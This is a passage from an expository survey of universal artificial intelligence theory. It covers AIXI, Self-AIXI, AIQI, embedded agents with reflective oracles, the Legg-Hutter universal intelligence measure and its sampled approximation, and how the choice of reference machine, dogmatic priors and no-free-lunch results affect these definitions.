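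Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to read the lost probability as ignorance. On this reading, a program that stops producing output has made no prediction, and the missing probability could belong to any continuation. The agent then judges each policy by the least favourable way of assigning that probability. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, this gives the standard formula again, so the two readings agree on AIXI and differ only for other utility functions. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one, as Solomonoff proposed for M, would make the dangerous action worth 2 and reverse the choice. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the lost probability corresponds to a real chance of death, and Wyeth repeats this doubt in *AIXI with general utility functions*, his own summary of the work. AIXI's formula therefore depends on a convention about missing probability,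 as well as on the choice of reference machine, lifetime and reward.

### Agents without a planner or a world model

AIXI is not the only universal agent with a short definition. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replaced its planning with a prediction of its own behaviour. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ, over policies. Each policy in ζ is a hypothesis about how the agent itself will act, and it gains or loses weight as the agent observes its own actions. The rule is

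a = argmax_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a)

This rule differs from AIXI's in one symbol. Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) is the average reward of taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts, whereas AIXI assumes it will behave as well as possible afterwards.

In the lever game with four pulls, suppose ζ initially predicts that the agent will pull at random after its first move. Trying R first is then worth 1.73 and pulling L first is worth 2.00, so Self-AIXI skips the experiment that AIXI would make, because it does not expect to use the information. But each action it takes is at least as good, by its own estimates, as what ζ predicted. That action enters the history, ζ comes to predict better choices, and the estimates of future reward go up. In a long enough life, these improvements replace the search through possible futures.

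Catt and colleagues prove that the gap between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero on average, under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the hypotheses in ζ. The second is that the agent's shortfall from the best possible performance is not much larger on paths it avoids than on the path it follows. They only conjecture that the second condition holds, and Wyeth later objected that the assumptions lacked justification. They also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five small environments, where the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

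*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the model of the environment as well. Its agent, AIQI, predicts the return, which is the discounted reward over the next H steps, directly from the history and the action under consideration. It learns to do this from the returns that followed its earlier actions. The return for a recent step is not yet known because it depends on future rewards, so AIQI adds one past return to its record every N steps, where N is at least H. A mixture of return predictors, built like the mixtures in Solomonoff induction, then predicts how the record continues. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random.

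Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's shortfall eventually falls to or below any chosen tolerance and stays there. For a tolerance of 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent meets the theorem's conditions if it acts at random once in a thousand steps, looks 66 steps ahead, rounds returns down to the nearest thousandth and records a return every 104 steps. The agent may need an enormous amount of experience before the guarantee takes effect.

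AIXI has no such guarantee. Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can bring its shortfall below 1/4 in every environment, and AIXI is deterministic. Occasional random actions make the guarantee possible. It is weaker than it may seem, though, because it compares the agent with the best that is still possible from its current position, so an agent that has already gone through the wrong door still meets it perfectly. Catt and colleagues, who chose a different standard for Self-AIXI, cite a proof that agents with strong guarantees of this sort are certain to die.

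AIQI also learns poorly from watching others. If it watched only games between chess novices, it might predict a poor return for a strong opening, because novices misplay the positions that follow. AIXI would learn the rules from the same games and work out how to play. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI lacks the self-optimising property for this reason.

So neither planning nor a model of the world is essential to a universal agent. AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI all use a universal mixture and a rule for taking the action with the best predicted result. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI and AIQI make predictions that concern their own behaviour, so their hypotheses have to include an accurate description of themselves. Researchers call this condition a grain of truth, meaning that the mixture gives positive weight to what is actually the case. Catt and colleagues assumed this condition and left open which classes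 of policies satisfy it.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI avoids this demand because its formula places the agent outside the world it acts in. The agent enters the calculation only as a list of actions fed to the program q. A program can represent the robot's arm breaking or its camera failing, since these change the percepts, but it can't represent heat slowing down the calculation of the argmax, because that calculation doesn't take place inside any program.

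The separation breaks down when the world contains another agent of the same kind. The mixture ξ covers environments that a program can compute, or at least approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. If two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment, so neither has the true environment among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that ξ's dominance then no longer extends to the true environment, so nothing guarantees that the agents' predictions of each other converge, or that their play settles into a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing only its own policy.

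Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. Suppose agent 2 adds agent 1's policy to its list. Its mixture changes, and so does its best policy, which may now be missing from agent 1's list. If agent 1 adds that policy, its best policy changes too. The agents need a class of hypotheses rich enough to contain the best agents defined over that same class.

The known solution gives every program access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite, which is the contradiction that rules out the program H in Turing's proof. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random when the probability in question exactly equals the threshold. Suppose a program queries whether it prints a 1 with probability above one half, then prints a 0 if the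 answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist, and Leike, Jessica Taylor and Fallenstein showed a year later that some of them are limit-computable. An AIXI that uses one has other agents like itself among its hypotheses. Kim and Lee use the same device to give AIQI its grain of truth.

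The definition now depends on an oracle as well as a reference machine, and more than one oracle meets the conditions. If a program asks the same question and prints 1 for yes and 0 for no, either answer is consistent, so someone has to choose one. Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. They prove that such a predictor exists, but it is also self-referential and much less elementary than a sum over programs.

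They also change the agent. Each of its hypotheses is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, and simpler universes get more weight. Wyeth and Hutter tried a single mixture of this kind without an oracle in another 2025 paper, but according to Meulemans and colleagues, that agent still lay outside its own class of hypotheses and failed to learn from certain sequences. The self-referential machinery lets the embedded agent treat its own choices as evidence, because a universe that predicted an action gains weight when the agent takes it. In AIXI, actions are inputs to the programs, so taking one never changes any program's weight.

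The difference shows in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. An agent that takes the other's move as fixed defects, since defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's choice expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. With these payoffs, it would cooperate whenever it thought the other player had more than a 5/7 chance of matching its move. Meulemans and colleagues show that the preference for simple universes makes some expectation of similarity unavoidable, because a universe whose inhabitants resemble one another takes fewer bits to describe.

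Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason this way. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Under causal decision theory, it considers only the action's effects, so it defects even against an exact copy of itself. The two theories coincide for AIXI, but the definition of an embedded agent must include one or the other. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule because it allows new ways to cooperate and fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily separate causes from correlations.

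## The Legg-Hutter measure of universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter measure the intelligence of other agents with the same mixture that AIXI uses to choose its actions. They wanted one scale for people, animals and machines, which IQ tests cannot provide because an IQ score only compares a person with other people. They distilled the roughly 70 informal definitions they had collected into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

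### From a sentence to a formula

Each part of the sentence has a counterpart in the theory of AIXI. The agent is a policy. The goal is whatever the environment rewards, much as a trainer who cannot explain a task to a rat uses food instead. The "wide range" is the set E of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1. This limit on reward removes the need to choose a discount factor. A discount factor of 0.95, for example, would make the agent look only about 20 steps ahead, which is too few for some tasks.

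Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in E. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π earns in μ on average. Υ is the Greek capital upsilon.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they want the measure to reward agents that bet on simple explanations. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who does so on that turn. A less intelligent player who still answers at random may survive. E contains the game both with and without the gun, but the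 version without it has a shorter program and therefore more weight, so the sensible policy scores higher overall.

An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest description, not on how hard it is for an agent. For example, an environment with an intricate history that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does needs a long program, but every policy is optimal in it.

### From a random agent to AIXI

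Legg and Hutter do not calculate Υ for any agent, but they argue for a ranking. A random agent comes near the bottom, and only an agent that tries to fail would score lower. The random agent still scores above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue also scores very low. Suppose the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to write for the reference machine. Perfect play then adds at most 2^−1000 to the score, while an environment with a 20-bit program can add about a millionth. Deep Blue cannot adapt to even the simplest environments, and it loses far more there than it could gain at chess.

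A very basic learner does better. It keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, takes the best action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. It can exploit some regularity in most environments, but it misses others that are almost as simple. For example, one environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner cannot discover this because its table leaves out past actions, but a version that remembers the last two steps can.

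Both learners fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down on the next step gives a large one. Resting for two steps yields less than a fifth of the reward from climbing and sliding, but an agent that considers only the next reward will rest. A version that plans two steps ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter expect each of these extensions to raise Υ, since the extended agent can adapt to everything the simpler one could. They concede that for more complicated agents it is usually hard to establish which scores higher.

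AIXI has the highest score of all. The lever game in the previous section shows why. Divide its rewards by four, so that no total exceeds 1, and the weighted averages become scores on a small version of Υ that has only two environments. Pulling L four times scores 0.60, and trying R once before settling on the better lever scores 0.63. The full measure works the same way, because adding up an agent's average rewards, each multiplied by the weight of its environment, gives its average reward in the mixture of those environments:

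Υ(π) = V(π, ξ)

An earlier account, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, also uses the mixture ξ. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest average reward in ξ. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine.

Υ is derived from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter defined to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top ranking under Υ is therefore no evidence that AIXI is intelligent. The case for its intelligence depends on whether the formula captures what people mean by "intelligence".

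### AIXI as a ceiling

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the measure to describe how far machine intelligence could go. On its scale, artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The scale ends at AIXI, which computable systems can approach but not reach.

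Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a learning method, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, they say, a more specialised learner might win on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI is certain to overtake it only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones. They also say that they do not use the score literally, but need it to show that intelligence lies on a continuum with a top.

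The definition sets a maximum score, but we can't determine how far below it people fall, since nobody can calculate Υ for people or for the top-scoring agent. Legg and Hutter leave the human score open. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but they note that much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

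### An estimate from random programs

Υ is uncomputable, but sampling can estimate something close to it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated programs at random, ran each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards an agent earned. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so a plain average already includes the weighting, without computing K. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

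Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle the program read the agent's recent actions and wrote a reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, never read input, or never wrote output. They replaced the bounded total reward with undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of cycles.

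One bit of each program determined whether its rewards changed sign, so every environment had an equally likely counterpart with the opposite rewards. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both, so its average score is zero. The random agent therefore scores zero, as would Deep Blue, because its moves depend only on the position on the board.

Legg and Veness compared six agents. One acted at random. Freq tracked the average reward of each action and ignored observations. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) were forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI was a computable approximation of AIXI. Every agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower to run, faced 10,000 sampled programs in each test.

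In Legg and Veness's tests with 100,000 cycles per environment, the scores rose in the order just given. With fewer cycles the scores fell, and MC-AIXI ranked lower because its more elaborate model of the world took longer to learn. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping once its model looked back eight symbols, but the error bars were too wide to be sure.

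Legg and Veness found that a rough version of Υ puts six learning programs in the order that researchers expected. The order stayed the same after several changes to the machine, such as giving its tape 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. But these were small modifications of a single language, and Legg and Veness describe their result as one data point. They also say that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

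Almost 40 per cent of the sampled environment programs had ten symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five did nothing very interesting. By about 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. People may have no advantage in such environments. Legg and Veness cite an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which human players did no better than simple Q-learning in small environments with random structure.

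### Simple environments decide the score

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) objects that Υ is biased toward agents that do well in simple environments. He writes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score.

The figure of 100 cannot be right for every reference machine. A machine that required each program to start with 200 zeros would have no programs that short. Long programs can also matter collectively because there are so many, and Legg and Veness found that a significant share of their sample had 20 symbols or more. But a more careful version of the objection holds. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, and no environment gives a total reward above 1. For any reference machine, there is therefore a finite list of environments such that the infinitely many others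 together contribute at most 0.01 to any agent's score.

The ability to run a hospital might add almost nothing to an agent's score, because a program that simulates a hospital is very long. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) proposes measuring complexity relative to a body of knowledge about the world. Given a description of human anatomy and common diseases, describing the hospital takes far fewer extra bits. Legg and Veness suggest a reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, and Genewein and colleagues consider giving extra weight to tasks of present or future human interest. Any of these changes would bring the score closer to what people care about, but the definition would then have to include the anatomy, the physics or the list of interests, and it is short partly because it leaves them out.

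Alexander's own proposal drops the weights. He treats environments as voters, each of which votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward there, by any margin. Counting infinitely many votes requires a free ultrafilter, which determines which sets of voters win. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit one. Alexander can prove theorems about such elections, for instance that teams of a certain kind do better when each member does better, but he considers the elections useless for actual calculation.

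### A table that scores almost as well as AIXI

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass as human in conversation, and so pass the Turing test, by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would seem intelligent without thinking. Legg and Hutter accept that the same objection applies to Υ and to any other test of behaviour. They reply, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", because an agent with a high score can solve a huge range of problems however it does so. They respond in much the same way to John Searle, who argued that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything. If understanding affects performance, Υ already counts it, and if it does not, it is irrelevant to their goal of building capable machines.

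A finite table of actions can come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Some finite list of environments carries nearly all the weight, and because total reward is bounded, there is a step by which AIXI has collected nearly all the reward it can expect in each of them. The table stores AIXI's action separately for every possible history up to that step. Agents in this theory receive their observations and rewards from a finite set, so the table is finite and an ordinary computer could run it. The table exists, although no program could be relied on to fill it in.

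So a high score does not imply a compact mechanism, although no machine that someone could build would achieve one with a plain table. With ten possible percepts per step, a table covering 100 steps needs about 10^100 entries, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. A real machine with a high score would have to generate most of its answers from something much smaller, which could be a single general method or many thousands of special-purpose routines. Legg and Hutter use the second possibility as an objection to IQ tests for machines, since a collection of programs for completing shapes and number sequences might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless elsewhere. Υ covers more environments, which makes such a collection much harder to assemble, but like an IQ test it measures only the agent's behaviour.

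### Efficiency and Chollet's alternative

Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected make efficiency part of intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter think this requirement is either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Υ does favor agents that learn from little data, though, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime.

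François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, judges a system's intelligence by how little information it needs to become skilled at a task, according to the summary in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (Bennett, 2022). If two programs are equally good at chess, the one that needed ten games to learn is more intelligent on this view than the one that needed a million. If the information stored in a system counts too, the giant table does very badly, because it has to contain every answer before it starts.

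Bennett objects that Chollet's formal measure also depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so it is uncomputable too and, he suggests, subjective for the same reason. He proposes that a learner should prefer the rule that applies most widely over the one with the shortest program. For example, the rules for how chess pieces move apply to every game, while someone who has memorised a set of games has a separate rule for each. His proof that the most widely applicable rule is the most likely to generalise assumes that all tasks in a given finite vocabulary are equally probable. This makes the preference computable, but the result still depends on the vocabulary.

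Chollet's tests apply his idea without calculating either formal measure. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, places a system in unfamiliar environments, where stored answers are of little use. Humans can solve all of these environments.

### Whether anything is generally intelligent

Some researchers reject generality as the standard. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, dismissed the concept on a podcast in December 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

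The Legg-Hutter measure helps to separate universality from generality. Strictly, universal intelligence is performance across all computable environments, and by that standard LeCun has a point that people are not general. Legg and Hutter themselves suspected that the human brain is quite specialised, and the Q-learning experiment gives this some support. But Υ is a matter of degree, so a person can be far more general than Deep Blue and still fall far short of AIXI. Showing that people are not universal therefore does not show that the word "general" is meaningless.

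LeCun also co-authored *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a different goal. The paper questions whether humans are truly general, and argues that AI should specialise and aim for superhuman performance in its specialities. Its target is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps where humans have no ability.

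Goldfeder and colleagues differ less from Legg and Hutter than their title suggests. A system that can learn anything important needs a wide range, and someone still has to decide how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues would weight tasks by their importance to people, whereas Υ weights them by program length. Importance is a much better guide to what a useful machine should do, but nobody can define it in one line. The larger disagreement is over how to build such a system. If specialisation is the best route to high performance, a system could meet their standard with many separately trained skills that share little beyond the learning mechanism.

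## Why the choice of reference machine matters

Solomonoff induction, AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure all weight hypotheses by program length, and a program's length depends on the reference machine it is written for. By the invariance theorem, switching from one reference machine to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. This is the usual answer to the complaint that the choice of machine is arbitrary. The theorem guarantees that the choice matters little to a predictor in the long run, but it guarantees much less over short runs and almost nothing for an agent that acts.

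### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Then there is a number c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Because V is universal, there is a translator t, a program that makes V treat the bits after t as a program for U. If p is the shortest program that makes U print x, then tp makes V print x, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + length(t). Likewise, a translator s in the other direction shows that K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) + length(s). Neither translator depends on x, so K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every string x, where c is the length of the longer translator.

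A similar argument covers the universal mixture. When V reads coin tosses as its program, they begin with t with probability 2^(−length(t)), and from then on V behaves like U reading coin tosses. Therefore

M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−length(t)) × M_U(x)

On any data, the total log loss of a predictor that uses V is at most length(t) bits higher than that of one that uses U. If the translator t is 10,000 bits long, the difference over a billion bits of data averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per prediction.

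The theorem puts no limit on the size of c. Let r be a record of a million coin tosses, and build a machine V from U. If a program starts with 0, V prints r. If it starts with 1, V runs the rest of the program on U. V is universal because it can run any program for U with a 1 added in front. The complexity of r is about a million bits on U and one bit on V. The translator that lets U run V's programs has to contain r, so c is about a million bits.

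Sterkenburg points out that a sequence's complexities per bit on any two fixed machines converge as the sequence grows. If the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed, however, the difference can be any size.

### Swapping two codes

The example with four hypotheses shows how changing the machine changes predictions. The rule "all ones" had a code of 2 bits and "repeat 1110" had a code of 5. Suppose another machine swaps these two codes and leaves "repeat 10" and the fair coin at 3 bits each. After the data 111, the products in units of 1/64 are 2 for "all ones", 16 for "repeat 1110" and 1 for the coin. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is (2 + 0.5)/19, or 0.13.

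| Data so far | Probability of a 1 next, original codes | Probability of a 1 next, swapped codes |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 1111 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1110 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The two machines give opposite forecasts after three symbols and similar ones after four, whichever symbol comes fourth. If the 1s continue forever, the machine with the original codes loses 2 bits in total and the other loses 5. The gap between their losses approaches 3 bits, the difference in length between the two codes, and never exceeds it.

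The correction is quick here because the competing rules predict different next symbols. Other hypotheses are much harder to tell apart. If a coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, each toss gives, on average, about 0.0003 bits of evidence that it is not fair. If the reference machine made the fair coin's code 10 bits shorter than the biased coin's, it would take about 35,000 tosses to make up the difference. A gap of 1,000 bits would take about 3.5 million.

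A machine can also make the repair take as long as anyone likes. Take any computable predictor ν, however strange, and mix it with M:

M′ = (1 − ε) × ν + ε × M

Every hypothesis in M keeps a positive share of its weight, so M′ is also a universal mixture and all the theorems about prediction apply to it. If ε is 2^−1000, M′ predicts almost exactly as ν does until ν's cumulative log loss exceeds M's by about 1,000 bits. A smaller ε makes this last longer. Ebtekar and colleagues note that universal priors can therefore take any form on sequences of a given finite length. So however much data we collect, we can get almost any forecast of what comes next by choosing a suitable universal machine.

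Both predictors still converge on the truth if the data come from a computable source. Sterkenburg adds that for any two universal predictors of this kind, there are uncomputable sequences on which their forecasts never come to agree.

### Why an agent does worse

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it has forecast, so it can discover its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose we change the lever game so that pulling R in environment 1 ends all reward forever, and the agent's prior gives environment 1 a probability of 0.9. In environment 2, R still pays 1 every time, and L pays 0.6 in both environments.

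With m pulls left, pulling L every time earns 0.6 × m. Pulling R now earns m if the agent is in environment 2 and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.1 × m, so L is better for every value of m. Pulling L first and trying R later does not help either, because L gives the same reward in both environments and so leaves the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. In the earlier version of the game, trying R was worthwhile if the agent's life was long enough, since a wrong guess wasted only one pull. Now a wrong guess wastes all the remaining pulls, so the possible loss grows in proportion to m, just as the possible gain does.

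If the agent is in environment 2, it loses 0.4 on every pull throughout its lifetime. As in the two-pull game, it never sees anything that would correct it.

A difference in length of just over three bits between the two programs is enough to produce such a prior, with its odds of nine to one. With a difference of exactly three bits in favour of environment 1, R is worth 0.11 × m and the agent never pulls it. If the two codes are swapped, R is worth 0.89 × m, so the agent pulls it at once and loses everything if it is in environment 1. The predictor recovered from a swap of the same size after one symbol, but the agent either never gets the evidence it needs or gets it too late to use it.

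### Dogmatic priors

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior can do this for any computable policy π, and not only for "always pull L". They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first deviation, ν pays a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They then define a new mixture:

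ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

The mixture ξ′ of ν and ξ is also universal, because it gives every environment a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so no observation can shift its belief from one to the other. If ε is 0.1, its belief stays at 91 per cent in ν and 9 per cent in ξ. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, disobeying π is worth at most 0.09, because it earns nothing in ν. As long as the expected value of following π under ξ stays above 0.1, the best action under ξ′ is always the one π would take. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a dogmatic prior, because the threat of getting no reward makes the agent follow an arbitrary policy.

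One example is a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If π is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π gets an average reward of 1/3 forever, although guessing at random would get it 1/2. A universal mixture that would predict well on its own can therefore predict badly when it guides an agent that plans ahead. The problem disappears if the agent looks only one step ahead, because it then ignores the risk that deviating from π leads to hell. It also disappears if the hypotheses include only environments where the agent can always get back to any earlier situation, provided the horizon keeps growing.

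Leike and Hutter also describe a prior under which AIXI has no preferences. Suppose the agent lives for m steps and has two actions. The machine reads the first m bits of its program as a key, and at each step where the key has a 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. The key's bits are coin tosses, so the rest of the program receives random actions whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties.

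Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. The invariance theorem for mixtures still holds, so ξ and ξ′ never differ by more than a constant factor, but a constant factor can change which action is best.

### Scores that move with the machine

AIXI is Pareto optimal, and the definition of Pareto optimality does not involve the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy, even one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart. Suppose a policy π were not Pareto optimal. Some rival policy would then do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so the two would have to act differently after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π does, and 0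 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

The Legg-Hutter score Υ distinguishes between agents, but how it ranks them depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter use a version with discounted rewards and a slightly wider class of environments, in which every score lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a machine gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI, built on a different machine, then scores at most 0.001, as does every other policy that starts with the same action, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

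Similar constructions work for any computable policy. Legg and Hutter argued that Deep Blue ranks near the bottom, but it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under a mixture that is dogmatic about its policy. A policy of doing nothing can also score that high, under a mixture that is dogmatic about doing nothing. Legg and Veness found a stable ranking when they estimated Υ in 2011, but they made only small changes to one programming language.

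Bill Hibbard had raised this problem in a 2009 article on bias and no free lunch in formal measures of intelligence. He argued that the Legg-Hutter measure can be unbiased only if the choice of universal machine is restricted. Alexander also doubts that anyone will prove interesting theorems about how Υ behaves in general. Such a theorem would either depend on the particular machine, which he thinks unlikely, or hold for all machines and so be weak.

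### No free lunch

If all possibilities are treated as equally likely, no learner can be expected to predict better than chance, so this is not a useful way to avoid choosing a reference machine. Suppose a quiz has three yes-or-no questions and the first two answers are known. Two of the eight possible answer keys fit them, and those two disagree about the third answer. Any learner's guess is therefore right for one key and wrong for the other, so over all eight keys every learner gets the third question right four times.

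This is a simple no-free-lunch theorem, and Ebtekar and colleagues give a larger example. An unknown function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three facts, and equal numbers of them return each of the nineteen possible outputs for 0. Most people would guess that the function returns its input.

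Statisticians often justify such a guess by saying that it belongs to a small family of functions, which is less likely to fit the data by luck. That argument gives no reason to choose straight lines here, because other families are equally small. Arithmetic in this setting wraps around after 18, so there are 361 straight-line functions. There are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and one of them fits the same three facts and returns 9 at the input 0.

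Experience does not settle the choice either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with one of the possible functions, in a world where a creature survives a day only if its function returns that day's input unchanged. After three days, the survivors have the right values at 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one in nineteen of these survivors lives through the fourth day, the same fraction as on the first. Selection preserves whatever bias the population started with and can't create one. The same counting argument applies to learning from past problems which kind of guess tends to work, because that is also a learning problem.

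David Wolpert and William Macready proved a no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation, in which every algorithm performs equally well on average over all possible problems. It applies to any set of problems that stays the same when one shuffles which input goes with which output. According to *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019), McDermott thinks people often misinterpret these results and that the results mean little for many real-world problems. The objection is reasonable because real problems do not come in every shuffled version, but any claim about which versions do occur is itself an inductive bias.

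In Solomonoff induction, the reference machine supplies that bias. After 111, the original codes lose 0.20 bits if the next symbol is a 1 and 2.93 if it is a 0. The swapped codes reverse these losses. Each machine therefore loses 3.13 bits in total over the two possibilities, while a constant predictor that always gives probability one half loses 2. Each machine does better than the constant predictor on the continuation it favours, but its extra loss on the other is larger than this gain.

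### Natural machines and added exploration

One response to the bad priors is that nobody would choose such contrived machines. The machine that scrambles an agent's actions is certainly odd. Its shortest program has more bits than the agent's life has steps, so for a life of a million steps it adds a million bits to every program.

The machine behind a dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Leike and Hutter calculate that, with ε at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs about four extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary one. In the other direction, the translator has to include descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy π and ε. A policy such as "always pull L" has a very short description. So a rule that accepted only machines with short translators in both directions would exclude priors that are dogmatic about complicated policies, but it might admit ones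 that are dogmatic about simple policies. Leike and Hutter also point out that such a rule still requires choosing a reference machine from which to measure the translators.

Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines without any such starting point. By Leike and Hutter's account, he considered the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which is higher when the translator between them is shorter. One can picture a random walk in which each machine reads coin tosses and turns into whichever machine those tosses make it simulate. If the walk settled into a steady pattern, the share of time spent at each machine would be its natural weight. Müller found that no steady pattern exists, and Leike and Hutter call the attempt "remarkable but unsuccessful".

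The other remedy keeps the prior and makes the agent explore more. Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine it uses. But in the lever game, the two environments look the same until someone pulls R. An agent that is certain to do well eventually in environment 2 must therefore also pull R at some point in environment 1, which ends all its rewards. From then on the best possible value is zero, so the agent has no shortfall, like the agent behind the wrong door. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They doubt that a vanishing average shortfall is a good standard, and they leave open what the right one would be.

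Exploration therefore removes an agent's dependence on the reference machine only if the agent ignores what its prior implies about danger. An agent that never risks R depends entirely on its prior being right about R. When mistakes are irreversible, no rule avoids both problems, and an agent can do well only if its prior happens to suit its world.

### The information vantage point

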